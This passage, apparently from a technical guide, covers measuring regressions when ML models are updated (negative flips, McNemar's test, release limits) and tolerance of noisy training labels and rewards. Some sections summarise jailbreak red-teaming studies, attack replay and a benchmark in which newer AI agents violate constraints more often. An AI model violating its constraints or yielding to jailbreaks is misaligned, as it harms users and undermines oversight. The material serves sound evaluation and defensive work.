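Developers often replace a model because they have more data, a better architecture or a fault to fix. Suppose the invented classifier's old version got 9,500 of the 10,000 test images right, and the new one gets 9,550. The error falls from 5.0% to 4.5% whether the new version repaired 50 errors and introduced none, or repaired 200 and introduced 150. In the second case, some customers will find that the software now missorts pictures it used to sort correctly.

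### Counting flips

The 150 new errors are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, distinguish these from positive flips, which are old mistakes that the new version corrects. They give the example of a photo program whose update makes new mistakes on old photos, which feels like a step backward to the user even if the total number of errors has fallen. New mistakes can also break other software that processes the model's answers. For the invented update, the counts are:

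| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,350 | 150 (negative flips) |
| **Old version wrong** | 200 (positive flips) | 300 |

Papers define the negative flip rate with different denominators. Suppose the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 test examples right, and the new version gets 150 of those wrong. Yan and colleagues divide by all test examples, which gives 1.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the examples that the old version got right, which gives about 1.6%. The choice matters much more when the old version is weak. In one of Sheng and Lu's comparisons, the old model answered 951 of 3,000 questions correctly and the new one got 277 of those wrong, which is a rate of 29.1% by their definition and 9.2% by Yan and colleagues' definition.

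The number of negative flips can't exceed the new version's total errors, so it is hard to compare between models of different accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides negative flips by the new version's errors. For the invented update this is 150/450, so the old version was right on a third of the inputs the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues instead compare negative flips with the number expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. For this update the expected number is 0.95 × 0.045 × 10,000, or about 428, and the actual 150 flips are 35% of that.

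Retraining alone can cause many flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet from different random parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% without improving accuracy. Developers can measure this baseline by retraining the old version with a new random seed. If that produces 140 negative flips, the new data or architecture probably isn't the main cause of the new version's 150.

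### Testing whether the gain is real

The new version's 50 extra correct answers could be luck in which images the test set happened to contain. McNemar's test checks this using only the images that flipped. If the two versions were equally accurate on the whole population, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the 350 flips should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is

(positive flips − negative flips)² / (positive flips + negative flips) = 50² / 350 ≈ 7.1.

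If the two versions were equally accurate, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 7.1 less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the new version is more accurate on average.

Both versions were tested on the same 10,000 images and mostly misclassified the same ones. Taking this pairing into account gives a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.5 percentage points plus or minus 0.37, which excludes zero. A tester who treated the scores as coming from different sets of 10,000 images would get 0.5 plus or minus 0.59, which includes zero, and would miss the improvement. The separate 95% intervals for the two error rates would not reveal it either, because they overlap, at about 4.6% to 5.4% and 4.1% to 4.9%.

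McNemar's test treats all errors as equally important. Suppose that 12 of the 150 negative flips are among the 100 night-time pictures, where the new version repaired only two errors. The night-time error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the test on all the pictures still shows an improvement. The test would also show no difference between two versions with 150 flips in each direction, even though the new version got 150 pictures wrong that the old one had got right.

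A statistic below 3.84 does not show that an update is harmless. On a test set of 500 images, eight positive flips and 12 negative ones give a statistic of 0.8. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.0, so the developers don't know whether the update did harm.

### Running the comparison

The tester runs both versions on the same images, with the same labels and the same scoring. If someone has corrected a label since the last release, she scores the old version again. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the change in the test. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much more often language models give unsafe responses under attack. It reports an average increase of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous release, but warns against reading the drop as direct evidence that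 models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and automatic graders had all changed.

For every image, she records the label, both versions' answers and their confidence, so that anyone can later find and inspect the flips. Some will turn out to be images with wrong labels, where the old version gave the wrong label and the new one did not. The record should also identify the version of the test program, because changing it can alter the results even when the model stays the same.

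Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found that a small change in accuracy can hide changes in individual test results. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, and the model has to pick the possible one under four settings. Their scoring program mistakenly included zeros from padding in its averages. Fixing this moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but changed the outcomes of 11 tests.

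Another revision changed how much of the video the model used for its predictions. Accuracy rose to 51.1% even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, because the accuracy figure excluded tests on which the four settings split evenly, and there were now more of those. Results got worse on 114 tests and better on 100. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of these changes may be one guess replacing another. A release rule that only required accuracy not to fall would still have passed both revisions without anyone checking individual tests.

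#### Known failures and critical groups

Developers keep separate test suites for the failures they care about most, because the main test set may contain few examples of them. Lakera, a company that sells security software for AI systems, recommends adding each tricky input that the model fails on to a set of "difficult cases" and testing the model on that set after every retraining. It also suggests separate sets for different conditions, locations and groups of users.

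A suite of pictures that the current version gets wrong can only show improvement. To detect the return of an old fault, developers also need to include pictures that an earlier version got wrong and the current one gets right. If they trained the model on those pictures, they should add similar ones that weren't used in training. The suite's score, like a score on ImageNet-A, doesn't estimate R(f), so developers should report it separately.

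An application built on a language model can get worse even if nobody changes the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed suite whenever the developers change the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection. The suite tests for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information, but doesn't require the outputs to match the old version's word for word.

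The format of a model's output needs separate checks too. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A person could read either answer, but a program expecting Python code would fail.

#### Repeated runs

Many language models give different answers when asked the same question more than once, so flips occur even without an update. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, running it twice will produce an apparent negative flip on about 9% of questions (0.9 × 0.1). In the Claude comparison, a database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without notice, but one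 run a day isn't enough to distinguish this from ordinary variation.

The tester should ask each question perhaps ten times under each version and compare the shares of correct answers. She should treat each question as one observation, because ten answers to the same question are not independent. A paired bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each question together, and recalculating the difference between the versions each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval for the difference.

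#### A release threshold

The developers should set acceptance limits before they see the results. For the invented classifier, they might require that the interval for the change in accuracy exclude losses greater than 0.2 points, that no more than 200 images flip from right to wrong, that night-time error rise by no more than three points, and that the new version pass every test for previously repaired failures. The update meets the limits on accuracy and total flips, but night-time error has risen by ten points, so they don't release it.

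If the developers had set the limits after the test, they could easily have dismissed ten extra night-time errors as acceptable because the new version gave 50 more correct answers overall. Small groups of test pictures produce false alarms, so the rule should also state what to do after a failure. For example, the developers might collect 1,000 more night-time pictures and test both versions on them.

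### Regressions in recent updates

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates within families of language models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and published weights. The researchers made each model choose its most probable next word fragment at every step, so that random variation would not cause flips. Their rates use the questions that the old model got right:

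| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | Simpler mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

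Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every comparison had negative flips. The highest rate, 55.2%, came from a Mistral update that raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 points but failed 248 of the 449 problems the old model had solved. Some of the multiple-choice flips probably occurred on questions the old model had guessed correctly, especially on GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The HumanEval rates are based on only 10 to 17 flips per update. The tested models are also much smaller than today's leading models and ran without a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

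Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that could identify a negative flip when the correct answer is unknown. On MMLU-Pro, flips were concentrated among questions the old model had been unsure about. On HumanEval, the old model's confidence predicted flips barely better than chance, so a tester can't save effort there by rechecking only the uncertain cases. The researchers then tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they examined, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They had chosen the warning signs after seeing the results, so even this gain is probably larger than it would be in use.

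A new version can also be less safe than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran the same scenarios on nine pairs of old and new models. The new model violated constraints less often in five pairs and more often in four. The largest increases in the violation rate were 22.8 percentage points for a Grok model and 14.9 for a GPT model, and the paired bootstrap intervals for both excluded zero.

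#### Replacing a search component

The same accounting works for a retriever, the component that finds passages for a language model to use in its answer. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, an older word-matching method, with each of three neural retrievers. They tested them on three collections of questions and counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared in the top k results, for five values of k. In all 45 comparisons, the replacement succeeded on more questions than BM25 but also had negative flips. When only the top result counted, the replacements failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded.

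When each search returned ten results, a retriever called E5 raised the number of successful searches on one collection from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452. It fixed 1,422 failed searches but failed on 63 that had previously succeeded. E5 had been trained on questions from that collection, so its gain may be smaller elsewhere. The share of successes lost also depends on how success is defined. On a collection whose questions need several passages, the three retrievers lost about 2% of BM25's successes when finding one relevant passage was enough, but 12.3% to 17.3% when the search had to find all of them.

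Many of these losses would not have changed the final answer. Irankhah and Arif took 143 questions on which one retriever had caused a flip, and gave a language model the passages from before and after the update. With BM25's passages, from before the update, the model answered 119 questions wrongly and 24 correctly. After the update, it got all 24 of those wrong. Testing only the retriever would overstate how many answers the update had made wrong, so developers should also compare the answers that users receive.

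Merging the old and new rankings reduced the flips, but sometimes also reduced the net gain. On the collection where E5 did so well, one merging method cut another retriever's negative flips from 97 to 23 and its net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

### Training a version that flips less

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs move away from the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. When they retrained the same network on ImageNet, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new model's error from 30.29% to 30.47%.

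Flips are harder to avoid when an update adds classes. If the invented classifier also had to learn coyotes, some of its wolves and dogs would end up close to the new class. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, try to preserve the old classes' margins, meaning how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. During training, they add a constant to the scores of all the new classes. The model has to learn stronger evidence for the old classes to offset it, so the old classes keep a wider margin when the researchers remove the constant after training.

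This alone would make the model worse at the new classes, so the researchers also train it to imitate both the old version and a new model trained on all the classes in the usual way. They give extra weight to the examples those two models get right.

The old model was trained on half the classes of a dataset and the new one on all of them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 14.04% to 9.26%, and error fell slightly from 39.12% to 38.55%. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost no change in error. Using the constant without the imitation gave a rate of 7.71% and increased the error by more than one percentage point. The method requires training an extra model and tuning the constant for each dataset, and most of the negative flips remain.

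### Replaying saved attacks

Developers can keep a suite of attacks in the same way. Whenever someone makes the model fail on purpose, the developers save the input and the model's response, and try the input again after every update. If the attack works again, a weakness they thought they had fixed has returned.

Each attack on a language model needs to be tried more than once. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give answers it should refuse. It ran each one ten times and scored the responses from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores covered the whole range. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing in a single replay, but only about an 11% chance of failing in ten independent replays in a row.

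A new version can pass the replay and still be as easy to attack as the old one, because the attacker fitted the saved inputs to an earlier version. For example, an attacker might find a tiny change to a photograph that makes the old classifier call a dog a wolf. Retraining shifts the boundary between the two classes slightly, so this exact change may stop working while a slightly different one succeeds.

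In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) run a new search for successful attacks against each version of a model. They count a robustness negative flip when the search finds no successful change to an image against the old version but finds one against the new version. They used 2,000 test images to compare seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had built to resist attacks. Even when the replacement had higher robust accuracy, attacks succeeded on some images where they had failed against the old model. These counts are estimates because the search can miss successful attacks. Missing one on the old version can create a false flip, and missing one on the new version can hide a real flip.

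Studies of language models also show why testing with old attacks can give false reassurance. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better, but this may be because developers trained those models on the published attacks or the test prompts. *SoK* (2026), a survey, also found large improvements in some recent models and ran two extra experiments to check whether exposure to its public set of harmful requests could explain them.

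*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searched for new attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks that produced harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Yet Gemma 3 was the easiest of the four to attack in all three runs of the search. A tester who only replayed attacks saved from earlier generations would have seen few succeed and could have concluded that Gemma 3 was safe.

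Even small updates need a new search for attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to the same set of attacks improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain disappeared in Fable 5.1. If the developers have also changed a defence, the search should include adaptive attacks.

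## Measuring tolerance of noisy training data

Wrong labels in a training set can damage the model. To estimate R_noise(A), a tester adds errors to the training data, retrains the model and scores it on correctly labelled test images, since wrong test labels would distort the score. The result depends on both the kind and the number of errors added.

### Kinds of noise

A transition matrix describes labelling errors with one row for each true class and one column for each label. The entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i gets label j, so the diagonal gives the probabilities of correct labels and each row adds up to 1. For the tired labeller who marked 500 of the 5,000 wolves as dogs, the wolf row has 0.9 under "wolf" and 0.1 under "dog", and every other row has a 1 on the diagonal.

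The simplest kind is uniform noise, also called symmetric noise. Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely, so with K classes the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and the others are ε/(K − 1). Class-dependent noise allows any other matrix. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, describe two common versions, one that moves errors to the next class on the list and one that swaps classes in pairs. Two matrices with the same share of wrong labels can be very different:

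| 18% of labels wrong | Dogs labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "wolf" | Dogs with each of the other eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82% | 2% | 2% |
| Dogs and wolves swapped | 82% | 18% | 0% |

With input-dependent noise, the probability of an error also depends on the image. Suppose a fifth of the dog pictures are blurred, and labellers call 82% of the blurred dogs wolves but only 2% of the sharp ones. Overall, 18% of dogs have the label "wolf", as in the second row of the table. But most blurred dogs have the wrong label, so a model can learn that blurred dogs are wolves.

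Noise can also affect the input features while the label stays correct. For example, a scratched lens can mark photographs, and a decoding error can fill a web page with random characters. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, point out that damaged inputs may follow a different distribution from the inputs the model is meant to handle. They also cite early experiments by Quinlan, in which wrong labels generally mattered more than errors in the features.

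### Estimating the noise already present

Before adding label errors, the tester needs to know roughly how many the training set already has. She can draw 500 training images at random and have careful annotators label them again without seeing the original labels. If 40 of the original labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated noise rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6% to 10.4%.

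This assumes that the new labels are right and that each image has only one right label. In CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish that were officially labelled "flatfish" but that new labellers tended to label "man". A tester who counted these as errors would overestimate the noise. The sample is also too small to estimate a transition matrix, because it has about 50 images and four errors per class, and each row of the matrix has nine kinds of error.

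Confident learning, the method behind the audit of ten public test sets, can estimate the matrix from a model's predictions instead. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (*Confident Learning*, 2019) use cross-validation to get predicted probabilities for every image. For each class, they set a threshold equal to the average probability the model gives that class on images with that label. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, an image labelled "wolf" to which the model gives a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a dog mislabelled as a wolf. If an image reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts towards the most probable of them. An image that reaches no threshold is not counted.

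Suppose 5,000 of the training images are labelled "wolf", and 4,000 of them count as wolves, 200 as dogs and 800 as no class. The method scales the counts up to the full 5,000, which gives 5,000 × 200/4,200, or about 238, mislabelled dogs. Repeating this for every label gives an estimated number of images for each pair of true class and label. Dividing these numbers by the total for each true class gives the transition matrix. The thresholds matter because a network may be overconfident about one class, which raises its average probability for that class and therefore the threshold.

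Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly if the noise depends only on the true class, each label is more common on its own class than on any other, and errors in the predicted probabilities don't push images across the thresholds. The blurred dogs violate the first condition. A model that has learned to classify them as wolves will predict their wrong labels, so the method won't flag them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found this kind of mismatch on CIFAR-10, where the label errors that confident learning flagged differed from the ones people recognised.

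A tester can combine the two approaches by relabelling samples of both the flagged and the unflagged images. Suppose confident learning flags 4,000 of the 50,000 images, and annotators find that 120 of 200 flagged images and 17 of 500 unflagged ones have wrong labels. The tester would then estimate that 2,400 flagged and 1,564 unflagged images are mislabelled, or 7.9% of the training set. About 40% of the errors would be in the unflagged images.

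### Adding noise and retraining

For the main experiment, the tester starts with the cleanest labels she can get and chooses one type of noise and several noise rates. For the invented classifier, she replaces 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels with classes drawn at random, and saves a list of the changes so others can repeat the test. She corrupts the validation labels at the same rate and keeps the test labels clean.

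She then makes five corrupted copies of the data at each rate and trains three models on each copy with different random seeds. The three models trained on a copy share its wrong labels, so she averages their scores before calculating the spread between copies. If the five averages at 20% replacement have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% interval for their mean extends about 0.4 points either side. She keeps the training settings the same at every rate. If the developers would retune the model for noisier data, she can add a second set of runs that includes the tuning.

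The invented results are:

| Labels replaced | Labels actually wrong | Accuracy on clean test labels | Apparent accuracy on equally noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 9% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| 40% | 36% | 86.0% | 55.6% |

The tester plots the third column against the second. The curve gets steeper as noise increases. The first nine points of wrong labels lower accuracy by 1.5 points, while going from 18% wrong to 36% lowers it by another 5.8. Developers can use a curve like this to decide whether cleaning the data is worth the money, provided the real errors in their data resemble the ones the tester added.

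The second column differs from the first because a random draw from ten classes picks the original class one time in ten. Replacing 20% of the labels this way therefore makes only 18% of all labels wrong. Drawing the replacements from the other nine classes makes the full 20% wrong. Papers use both methods, so "20% noise" can mean either.

The table is also accurate only if all the original labels were correct. If 8% were already wrong, replacing 20% of the labels would leave 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 90% = 24.4% wrong, and the score at "0%" would already include the damage from the original errors.

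Testing on noisy labels causes a larger mistake. If the test labels have the same noise as the training labels and the model's errors are independent of it, then for a replacement rate p the apparent accuracy is

(1 − p) × true accuracy + p/K.

At 20% replacement, this is 0.8 × 91.8% + 2% ≈ 75.4%. The tester would report a loss of nearly 20 points when the real loss is 3.2. She could calculate the true accuracy by reversing the formula, but only if the independence assumption holds. A model that has learned the labellers' habits will repeat some of their mistakes and score higher than the formula predicts.

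Replacing labels both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones. To separate the two effects, the tester can delete the 9,000 mislabelled images and train on the other 41,000. If the resulting model scores 94.2%, having fewer correct labels accounts for 0.8 points of the drop, and the wrong labels account for the other 2.4.

#### Clean labels that the user would not have

Using clean validation labels can make the results look too good. Networks tend to learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so clean validation labels can show when to stop training. A company whose labels are all noisy can't check this. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues gave two competing methods a similar advantage by reporting each one's highest score on clean test labels over several settings. They did not tune their own method this way.

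Noisy validation labels are still useful when the noise is uniform. At 20% replacement, every model's expected score is 0.8 times its true accuracy plus two points, so the ranking stays the same, but a one-point difference shrinks to 0.8 points. When the errors come from people confusing similar classes, the ranking can change, as it can on a test set with wrong labels. If the real user could afford 500 clean labels, the tester may use 500 too, but should report doing so.

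### Why random errors can do so little damage

Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that a learner can overcome random errors in its training labels with enough data. They considered rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a traveller is a smuggler. They assumed that each label is wrong independently with probability η, which must be less than one half because at one half the labels contain no information. The learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

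Suppose a rule is wrong on a share d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its disagreement rate is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. A rule with error above ε disagrees with at least ε(1 − 2η) more. The noise narrows this gap, but the correct rule still has the lowest expected disagreement. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square. To find a rule with error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

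m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ( ε²(1 − 2η)² ).

Noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 at a noise rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. With 1,000 candidate rules and both ε and δ set to 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples without noise, 23,500 at a noise rate of 20% and 212,000 at 40%.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and they don't predict the invented classifier's curve. The result assumes that one candidate is exactly correct, that the errors are random rather than chosen by an attacker, and that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird show that finding this rule is intractable in general, and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it.

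Models can tolerate much more label noise when there are more than two classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) study errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. They prove that, given unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this limit is 90%. Below it, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. But if labellers only ever mistake dogs for wolves, "wolf" becomes the most common label for dogs once more than 50% of dogs are mislabelled.

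### Memorising labels and learning from them

A large network can fit every label it gets, including the wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the real labels, the same network reached 100% and 85.8%. Training on random labels took only slightly longer with the same settings.

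They also tried rates between these extremes, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of the replacements were correct by chance. The networks reached 100% training accuracy at every rate, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. A tester therefore can't judge noise tolerance from training accuracy.

The experiment strongly influenced the theory of generalisation because it showed that a network's size and design do not explain why it works on new images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading this result as proof that deep networks cannot generalise, and concludes that useful bounds need to consider factors such as the data and the training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle the central question of why a perfect fit to the training data so often does no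 harm.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that neural networks can reach surprisingly high accuracy when trained on far more wrong labels than right ones. For every correctly labelled example, they added a fixed number of randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels per correct one, a network classified 91% of clean MNIST test digits correctly. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the correct class was among the network's top five answers 70% of the time.

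The researchers added noise without removing any correct labels, so these results don't mean that a company could let most of its existing labels go wrong. They found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones. More noise also required more correct data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, but 10,000 with fifty. The researchers also trained at four learning rates for each noise level and kept whichever performed best, but someone with only noisy labels might have picked a different rate.

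Rolnick and colleagues then skewed the random labels towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy on MNIST barely changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They suggested that this might explain why networks often do well on real data, where people confuse related classes. But in their experiments, every image of a class was equally likely to have any given wrong label.

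### Human errors are harder

To compare real mistakes with artificial ones, Wei and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of labels. "Random 1" uses the first worker's answers, and "aggregate" uses the majority vote. "Worst" contains a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one, so its labels are noisier than any real labeller's.

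The researchers also generated artificial errors with the same transition matrix as each human set. They trained a ResNet-34 on each human and artificial set in the standard way and measured accuracy on clean test labels. Accuracy was 92.9% with the original training labels.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors, same matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
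| Aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| Random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With about 17% of the labels wrong, the human errors lowered performance by 7.9 points and the artificial ones by 1.9. A tester using the artificial errors, even with a perfect transition matrix, would have underestimated the damage by a factor of about four.

The difference arises because people are more likely to mislabel some images than others. If errors had been equally likely on every image, all three workers would have been right on about 56% of the images, but all three were right on 59.8%. Harder classes could explain some of this, so Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images and compared the errors between groups. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that errors depended only on the class. The networks also memorised human errors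 more easily than artificial ones, which the researchers attribute to people mislabelling the more ambiguous images.

The gap depends on the training method and the dataset. DivideMix, a method designed for noisy labels, had scores with human and artificial errors that were within half a point of each other on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, standard training lost only 1.2 points more with human errors than with artificial ones. Still, the invented classifier's curve comes from uniform noise and probably overstates its tolerance of real labellers' errors. To check, its developers could have ordinary labellers relabel the training images, then compare a model trained on those labels with one trained on the corrected labels.

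### Noise in language-model training

Language models first train on huge amounts of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Noise at this stage is damaged text, and testers usually measure a model's tolerance of it by the model's prediction loss on clean text. In one such test, *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) replaces each training sequence with random tokens at a chosen probability and keeps the batch size, sequence length and optimiser settings the same.

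Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the training text of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise and by about 1% when 20% was. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% when the random tokens came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, even though that model's prediction loss was lower than with evenly spread noise. Using a more flexible classifier on top of the language model eliminated this drop.

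Larger models may be less tolerant. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting, and counted how often training diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply and stayed high. None of the runs on clean text diverged, but some runs on noisy text did, especially when the noise consisted of only a few different tokens. Higher noise rates and deeper networks made divergence more common.

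In one case, a 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with only 5% noise. Compared with 20 clean runs, that could be luck, but the trend across all the settings is much stronger evidence. Because most runs were fine and a few failed completely, a tester should report the share of failed runs as well as the average loss. Developers who test small models to avoid full retraining could miss this problem, since noise that a small model tolerates may make a larger one diverge.

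#### Preferences and rewards

Developers then train the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A wrong preference is a flipped yes-or-no label, as in Angluin and Laird's model, so a flip rate of 50% would leave no information. Flips introduced for the test add to any mistakes the annotators already made.

Two studies flipped preferences in Anthropic's HH dialogue data and trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They scored the models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), one model's win rate fell from 85.4% with no added flips to 69.8% when 40% of preferences were flipped. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*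 (2025), the same increase in flips lowered the win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%, averaged over ten seeds. Different models, settings or judges could explain the gap, so a developer can't assume that a published result on DPO's noise tolerance applies to her own training procedure. Tolerance also varies between training methods. In *CompassDPO* (2026), flipping up to 30% of the preferences in a safety dataset made every method perform worse, but by quite different amounts.

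Models also learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model's answer if it matches a stored solution or passes tests. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when the checking program makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on J, the probability of rewarding a correct answer minus the probability of rewarding a wrong one. Noise mainly slows learning if J is positive, but the model learns to give wrong answers if J is negative. When both kinds of mistake have probability η, J is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η, the same quantity as in Angluin and Laird's result.

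*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this with a checker that rewarded 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, so J was 0.7. Correcting the rewards for these error rates brought the models close to those trained with perfect rewards. The correction requires knowing the error rates, and the simulated mistakes were random.

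A wrong stored solution is a different problem, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the errors never average out. Transition matrices don't help either, because the possible wrong answers form an open set without class boundaries, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out.

Some studies have reported that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong solutions as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a dataset from one of these studies and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong solutions were correct. Some were valid alternative answers, and the checking program had failed to recognise others because of their format. Counting these solutions as wrong is the same mistake as counting every replaced label as wrong, but it is harder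 to notice.

Zhu and Kang removed the correct solutions and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the 12,769 problems that remained. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on clean data, and no better than when they rewarded it only for formatting its answer correctly. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong solutions, from 1.5% at 10% noise to 9.8% at 100%. At 50% noise, several algorithms meant to handle noise or stabilise training did no better than the basic one.

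They then repeated the comparison with real human errors, using a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the original 600 examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

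## Measuring resistance to poisoned training data

To estimate R_poison(A), a tester acts as an attacker instead of adding random errors. The tester alters the training data as harmfully as they can within the attack budget, retrains the model and measures how much of the attacker's goal they achieved.

### Three kinds of attack

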